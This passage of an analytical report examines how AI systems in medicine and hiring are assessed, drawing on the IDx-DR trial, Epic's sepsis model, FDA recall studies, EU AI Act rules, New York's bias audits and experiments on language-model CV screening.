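From August 2028 the same assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Medical device companies lobbied against this. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, which includes civil aviation, but the Digital Omnibus deal of May 2026 kept them under both laws.

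That settlement may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of the medical device rules under which the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of inspection companies, objected in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether. Its members earn money from assessments, but the warning fits the text of the proposal. The reform had not become law by early December 2026.

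### IDx-DR: a trial before sale

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is a program designed to screen for the condition in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The program then reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images.

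*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx's system on patients at ten primary care practices in the first half of 2017. IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff founded the company, so the safeguards matter. The researchers agreed the endpoints and statistical tests with the FDA beforehand. An outside contractor locked the software and held the results, so IDx could not adjust the program or look at the data early. Existing clinic staff, who had never photographed an eye, operated the cameras after four hours of training.

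Each patient then had a second set of photographs, taken by a certified photographer and covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the program's answers.

The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people enrolled. The program correctly flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, was 87.2% after a small statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, was 90.7%. Both exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't prove that true sensitivity exceeds 85%. It formally rejected the hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%.

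The experts produced no usable grading for 40 patients. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the program had been wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above 75%. The program also identified 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of its misses were less urgent cases.

An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory. Part of the ten-point drop came from a stricter test, because the experts could see areas of the retina that the program could not, and part probably came from ordinary use, with novice photographers and unselected patients. A regulator who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the program to miss three of every hundred sick patients, but in clinics it missed about thirteen.

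The FDA granted IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a De Novo authorisation in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have the program, but this figure measures sales, not accuracy in those clinics. When the company paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes only one picture of each eye, it ran a new prospective study at eight practices (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024) rather than assuming that the old result still applied.

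### The Epic sepsis model: a test after sale

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software is used in many American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model had no FDA clearance. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but the FDA's 2022 guidance classifies software that analyses patient data and raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a medical device.

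In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's model. They compared its scores with whether patients developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, ignoring scores calculated after sepsis began. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

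Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 183 of those stays involved patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the model could have helped.

Most of the gap between Epic's test results and Michigan's seems to come from what each side counted as success; the model itself had not deteriorated. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. It even used antibiotic orders as an input. In a later study reported by HealthITAnalytics,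 accuracy fell to about 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when staff suspect infection.

The poor result at Michigan was not unique to that site either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies, with a combined sample of more than 900,000, and reported a pooled value of 0.65.

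A model can also get worse after a fair test. In April 2020, Michigan's hospital turned off the Epic alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. No test in 2018 could have detected this distribution shift.

IDx-DR and Epic's model both did worse in practice than in their developers' tests. The manufacturer and the FDA learned this about IDx-DR before it went on sale, so the FDA could judge whether the lower figure was good enough. Hospitals had used Epic's model on patients for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. The comparison is imperfect, since a retinal photograph is much easier to grade than the onset of sepsis. But a prospective test with an independent definition of sepsis could have found the problem in 2018.

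### What share of the alerts is correct

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the Michigan study, the model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised 6,128 false alerts among 35,903 stays without sepsis, which is a specificity of about 83%. The prevalence was 6.6%. So

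PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

or one correct alert in eight. In a hospital with half as much sepsis, and the same sensitivity and specificity,

PPV = (0.33 × 0.033) / (0.33 × 0.033 + 0.17 × 0.967) ≈ 0.06

or one in sixteen. Nobody has changed the software, yet twice as many patients are checked for each real case, and nurses have more reason to start ignoring it.

The same formula gives a much better result for IDx-DR, partly because the program screens for a more common condition. Partway through the trial, the researchers began to recruit higher-risk patients to get enough cases. Among the 500 analysable patients who were not recruited this way, 97 had more than mild disease, a prevalence of 19.4%. At that rate, about 69% of the program's referrals would be correct.

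The second sepsis calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another, but they often differ. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An assessor therefore can't rely on a calculation that combines one hospital's sensitivity and specificity with another's prevalence.

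### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a replacement in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust its parameters to their own past records before switching it on. The first large outside test was *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included two researchers from the 2021 study, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. In each system, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

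| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alerts (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. The original model, run in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct.

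The model's performance also differed widely between sites. A larger share of alerts was correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan because the model raised far fewer false alarms there, even though MetroHealth has less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis, which on its own would lower the share. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same percentage. A regulator who had seen only MetroHealth's results would have badly overestimated the model's performance at Michigan. Each hospital also tunes the parameters, so the four were running slightly different models.

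Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores for such patients are unreliable. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although staff had presumably spotted many of these patients themselves.

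The model may also have influenced the data used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the alert is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

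According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, even though a bad result had been published.

### What recalls reveal

Few studies track how devices perform in hospitals, so researchers often use recalls as a proxy. Lee and colleagues checked FDA recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

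The newest study is less conclusive. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. The raw difference was again about threefold:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
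| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For devices with missing information, the estimated risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The researchers call this evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above one, which is a low threshold.

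Whether the product included hardware was a better predictor of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, against 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some faults that lead to recalls, such as an electrical fault in a scanner, are unrelated to the learned software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether products included hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result.

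Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. They depend on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it, and nobody may notice if a model misses a few more patients each year. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely may also issue more recalls than a careless one. Epic's original model doesn't appear in these studies because it was never cleared and so isn't on the FDA's list.

In the recall studies, manufacturers recalled only about one AI-enabled device in twenty, but many of the recalls came early, so clearance sometimes misses problems that appear within months. Devices with clinical evidence probably do somewhat better. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This seems a sensible compromise for products such as the sepsis alert, because hospitals could start using a promising system without the regulator permanently clearing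 it on thin evidence.

### One retrained model under three sets of rules

The patients a sepsis alert is used on may change after approval, so the evidence from approval may no longer apply to them even if the vendor never changes the software. If the vendor retrains the alert to keep up, that evidence describes the previous model. Regulators have to decide how much of the assessment to repeat.

Suppose a vendor retrains its approved alert on two more years of hospital records. The inputs and the intended use stay the same. On new test cases, sensitivity rises from 60% to 66% overall, but for patients over 80 it falls from 58% to 50%. (The figures are invented.)

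In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and this one could. It can avoid a new submission with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. The plan has three parts:

1. It describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as yearly retraining on new records.
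2. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the risks and benefits of these changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the plan limits the drop in sensitivity to five points in each age group, the vendor can't release this version under it. If the plan sets only an overall limit, the update can go to every hospital without another review. The plan's value therefore depends largely on whether the FDA required the right pass marks and whether the vendor tests each version on fresh cases. The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and IntuitionLabs reports that by 2025 about 10% of new AI clearances included such a plan.

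The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that documented its yearly retraining in advance can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as in the United States. If the provider didn't document it, someone has to decide whether a drop to 50% among the oldest patients affects compliance. Reasonable assessors could disagree, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

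For the sepsis alert, the notified body would review both the plan and any significant change the plan doesn't cover. For a CV-screening tool under internal control, the provider writes the plan, assesses the original system and decides whether an update is substantial. An outside authority might review that decision only after something has gone wrong.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If hospital staff adjust the alert's parameters in a way the vendor never planned, the hospital could become legally responsible for the alert's conformity assessment, which few hospitals are equipped to handle.

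In aviation, every change to a certified design needs approval. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics relevant to airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the authority. All other changes are major, and the authority usually examines them itself. A company other than the original manufacturer can apply for a supplemental type certificate, and a redesign that is extensive enough needs a new type certificate.

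Under the changed-product rule, the parts of an aircraft affected by a significant change must generally meet current requirements, not those that applied at the time of the original application. A change is significant if, for example, it invalidates assumptions behind the original certification. The rule allows exceptions where meeting current requirements would be impractical or would add little to safety. Manufacturers can benefit considerably from these exceptions. Boeing, for example, certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

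An aviation authority would treat the retrained alert as a new version that needs its own assurance. Engineers would start with a change impact analysis to identify which evidence is still valid. They could probably keep the hazard list and the tests of the computer, but they would have to repeat the tests of the model and explain the worse result for older patients before anyone used the new version.

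| | FDA change control plan | AI Act substantial modification | Aviation design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can approval cover future retraining? | Yes, within limits the FDA has accepted | Yes, if the provider planned and documented it | No, each version needs its own assurance |
| Who judges the retrained alert? | Manufacturer, against the agreed tests | Provider if within the plan, otherwise the notified body too | Manufacturer for minor changes, authority for most major ones |
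| Does an old product have to meet newer rules? | Not because of a planned update | The new assessment applies the Act's current requirements | Affected parts do after a significant change, with exceptions |

The American plan looks like the best fit for a system that needs regular retraining. The manufacturer must commit to a test before knowing the result, and someone outside the company must accept that test. Aviation's approach is safer for a single update but could leave hospitals with an outdated model while they wait. No plan for routine retraining should cover a change as large as Epic's second version, which had a different kind of model and different training labels. A fresh assessment would be reasonable for such a change under all three systems.

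### The monitoring data that are missing

To find out whether approval predicts performance, researchers would need to know the accuracy of a large number of devices, both at approval and in ordinary use a few years later, measured in the same way. Accuracy at approval isn't available for many devices. Only 505 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues examined had a reported clinical performance study. Accuracy in later use is available for even fewer devices.

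Part of the reason is that hospitals and clinics don't see most of the errors. A specialist examines the patients IDx-DR refers and discovers any false alarms, but nobody rechecks the patients it clears. At the trial's accuracy and a prevalence of 19.4%, about 33 of every 1,000 patients it cleared would have the disease. Experts could estimate this number by regrading a random sample of the photographs the program cleared, which would be a small expense for a product in 1,000 clinics.

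The samples don't need to be enormous. Measuring a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points takes roughly 175 patients with the disease, or 900 people screened. For a sepsis model that catches 60% of cases, the same precision takes about 370 cases. At the 3.3% rate of sepsis in the 2026 study, finding that many cases takes about 11,000 hospital visits, which a large health system can supply in a few months. The sites should be chosen at random from those using the product, since hospitals that volunteer for research may use it more carefully than others.

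Hospitals should also run each new version silently for a time before staff see its alerts, so that the alerts can't influence the diagnoses used to judge them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic models silently but could not, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Regulators would need to know which version produced each result and how many patients it had assessed. Aviation authorities can calculate failures per hour flown, but the FDA's adverse event database has no reliable count of uses.

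With such data, researchers could compare similar products that entered the market with different kinds of evidence. If devices tested in a prospective trial typically lost two or three percentage points of sensitivity in use, and devices cleared on old records lost fifteen, regulators would have a strong reason to demand trials. If both groups lost about the same, the money for trials would be better spent on checking how the devices perform at each hospital after installation.

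## Can fairness be specified and tested? Evidence from hiring

Engineers, pilots and regulators agree that a trim motor running the wrong way has failed, so they only have to settle how rare that failure must be. People assessing a CV-screening tool can agree on every number and still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. If the tool advances 20% of the men who apply and 15% of the women, the employer may think it assessed the applicants' experience accurately, while a rejected woman may think it discriminated, and either could be right.

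### What a provider has to show

The employment entry in Annex III of the AI Act covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers systems used on existing workers to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance.

For a CV-screening tool, the vendor's internal-control file would have to describe the jobs and applicants the tool is for, where the training data came from, and how the vendor looked for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If the tool learned from past recruiters' decisions, the vendor would have to ask whom those recruiters rejected. The file must also contain signed test reports, the tool's accuracy for particular groups, the metrics the vendor used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and an explanation of why the performance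 metrics are appropriate.

Since the Act names no measure of discrimination and sets no limit, a vendor could report the gap between 20% and 15%, argue that it reflects experience, and declare the tool compliant. The vendor could also choose a measure on which the tool looks better.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have a conventional measure. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

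impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 men and 75 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.98, so there is probably a real gap, but it could be small.

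Now suppose only 20 men and 20 women apply, and the tool advances four men and three women. The ratio is again 0.75, but one more woman would have raised it to 1. If the seven had been chosen at random, three or fewer would have been women exactly half the time. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.9, so the result is consistent with severe discrimination against either sex.

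The rule can also miss a real gap. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool advances 20% of the men and 17% of the women, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance with so many applicants. At the men's rate, 300 more women would have advanced. An assessor therefore needs the number of applicants and a confidence interval as well as the ratio.

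### Why fairness measures conflict

One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. Another, equalised odds, requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of advancing whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of unqualified applicants.

Suppose a job requires a licence held by 50 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, giving base rates of 50% and 20%. A screening tool reads CVs imperfectly, so in both groups it advances 80% of applicants with a licence and 10% of those without.

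| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed applicants who advance | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unlicensed applicants who advance | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants who advance | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The tool satisfies equalised odds exactly, but the impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53. To match the men's selection rate, it would have to advance 21 more women, and only four of the women it rejected have a licence. If it advanced all four, it would advance 100% of licensed women but 80% of licensed men, and 31% of unlicensed women but 10% of unlicensed men.

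Better software would not remove the conflict. If p is a group's base rate, t the share of qualified applicants who advance and f the share of unqualified applicants who do, then

selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

When t and f are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (t − f)

The gap in selection rates here is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, meaning the tool can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A more accurate tool has a larger t − f, and so a wider gap.

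A licence is easy to verify, but for most jobs the record of who was "qualified" consists of past recruiters' opinions. Suppose 40 women were suitable and recruiters recognised only 20 of them. A tool trained and tested on those records could satisfy equalised odds in testing while overlooking the same women the recruiters missed. The weight each measure deserves therefore depends partly on whether the difference in base rates is real, which can't be determined from the tool's test data.

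### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

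The audit calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median, which can be misleading when an employer reads only the top of the list. Suppose 1,500 men and 1,500 women apply, and 750 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the recruiter reads only the top 200, and they are 120 men and 80 women, the impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.67.

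New York's Local Law 144 requires a measurement but sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. The AI Act does set a requirement, but it doesn't specify how to measure compliance.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't need one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

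Employers may also have decided that publishing nothing was safer. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor ratio could help the plaintiff.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in their sample were above 0.8, because a single report contained about 30 ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 70% of such reports would include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also come from groups as small as the 20 applicants in the earlier example.

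Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing, and a group has a known applicants of whom s advanced, its true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

on the extreme assumption that everyone missing belongs to that group. Suppose the tool advances 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, a comfortable ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 15% and the ratio 0.75. If all of them were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.58. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure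 would be 28%. The second assumption is more plausible, but people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

Some audits were nearly worthless. The law permits artificial test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so its results reveal nothing about the tool. Auditors can also pool records from several employers, so an employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. In 54% of the audits, the auditor miscalculated at least one impact ratio, reporting a value above 1, which is impossible when dividing by the highest rate.

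A tighter standard could have prevented many of these faults. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

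The city accepted most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect more structured enforcement, though their consulting firm sells these audits and would benefit from it. The city let employers decide whether the law applied, set no minimum result and hardly checked the reports, so its experience doesn't show that compulsory audits must fail. Internal control under the AI Act has versions of all three weaknesses.

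### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown qualifications by giving a model two CVs that differ only in cues about the applicant's identity. If the outcomes consistently differ, the cues must be responsible.

The newest such study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), turned each of 2,484 CVs into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female ones.

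The CVs differed in their descriptions as well as their names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, because real descriptions often follow this pattern. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions, so a vendor that hides applicants' names would remove only part of it.

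In a test closer to screening, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, about the same gap as an earlier experiment found among human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

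The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how selective the employer is. If a tool advances 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes. If it advances 8% and 5%, the ratio is 0.63, which fails. A test in which the model advances half the applicants may therefore be a poor guide to the results for an employer who reads only the top 7%.

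Neither study checked whether the models chose the better applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking a CV that met a real job's requirements and adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. The model could pick the stronger CV or decline to choose. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one 99% of the time. When they differed by only one, it did so 87% to 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time. Llama 3.3 was correct at most 50% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose.

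For most models, over 90% of the errors were refusals to choose. These harm nobody if a recruiter then reads both CVs, but a tool that has to rank 3,000 applicants can't refuse. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified applicants, many picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The results also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, which fell by an average of nine points on real CVs from an online forum.

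Earlier experiments found bias in different directions. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female applicants. A 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan used a different kind of language model to match CVs to jobs and found that the models favoured names associated with women in only 11.1% of cases.

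These experiments show that identity cues can change a model's output, but the direction depends on the model, the question and the surrounding text. An assessor can't infer that a product is fair from a study of the model inside it, or assume that it disadvantages women or minorities. A useful test would run the vendor's finished tool with the employer's own job description and cut-off, and repeat this whenever the underlying model changes. The test is easy to run because it needs no demographic data on real applicants. It would catch a tool whose output changes with the applicant's name, but not one that gives weight to an irrelevant qualification that is more common in one group.

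### Workday and Colorado

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard it is to obtain evidence afterwards. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to thousands of employers, in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The proposed claims now also cover sex. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a June 2026 ruling also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

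The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked it to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse class actions on the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that they configure its features differently, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. Workday also says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their own expert didn't analyse age. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

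If Workday is right about the data, an age discrimination case has run for more than three years without the figures needed to calculate an impact ratio by age. A duty to collect and keep those figures would help courts even if no authority approved the software beforehand.

Colorado has moved away from assessment before use. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to carry out impact assessments. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the law's replacement to 14 May 2026, and the new law applies from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower than the 2024 law.

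A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out the main duties under Colorado's new AI law. Developers must tell employers about a tool's intended use, known limits and types of training data. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool, and must give rejected applicants a plain explanation within 30 days. Rejected applicants can also correct wrong personal data and request a meaningful human review. None of these duties requires a bias test. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and applicants can't sue under it.

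The detailed rules were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses will see the final version only shortly before they must comply. The attorney general has said he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". An explanation may help an applicant whose CV the software misread, but one person's rejection can't reveal a gap between groups.

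### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the Act's reliance on technical standards. The Act's requirements are broad, so the standards supply the detailed rules. CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, are private organisations with experience of products such as machinery but little experience of discrimination law. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while trade unions and civil rights groups mostly can't. The European Parliament has no veto over the standards.

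Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2024) that product safety law treats harm as a risk to reduce to an acceptable level, and that fundamental rights don't work this way. Under European law on indirect discrimination, a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. To decide whether an employer's practice meets that test, a court looks at its purpose, the alternatives and the circumstances of the case. A fixed ratio can't settle the question, and engineers who certify their own company's product are poorly placed to judge it.

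The licence example supports this criticism. With the same software and numbers, an impact ratio of 0.53 might be lawful for a job that needs the licence and unlawful for one that doesn't. If a harmonised standard accepted every ratio above 0.8, vendors could also adjust the scores until the ratio reached 0.81 and stop looking for the cause of the disparity.

Without a public minimum, each vendor chooses its own fairness threshold and may not disclose it. Courts can weigh the circumstances of a case, but few cases reach them. A measurable minimum at least lets an authority compare many tools and identify the worst. New York's audits also show the problems that arise when nobody specifies the measurement properly.

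The two positions can be combined. A standards body should settle the technical questions in calculating an impact ratio, such as how to treat missing data and how many applicants are enough. How large a gap should trigger action is a political question, which a legislature or equality authority should decide in public. A tool that failed the minimum would then have to be justified or changed, but passing would give no protection in a discrimination case. The AI Act already partly allows for this, because meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the Act's own requirements, not with discrimination law.

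### The evidence auditors would need

Much of the disagreement about a particular hiring tool is about whether its scores predict job performance. If they don't, the employer has no good reason to accept any gap between groups. If they predict it equally well for each group, the dispute shifts to whether employers should offset inequalities that arose earlier, in schools or previous jobs. Evidence can't settle that second question, but it can show which of the two questions is in dispute.

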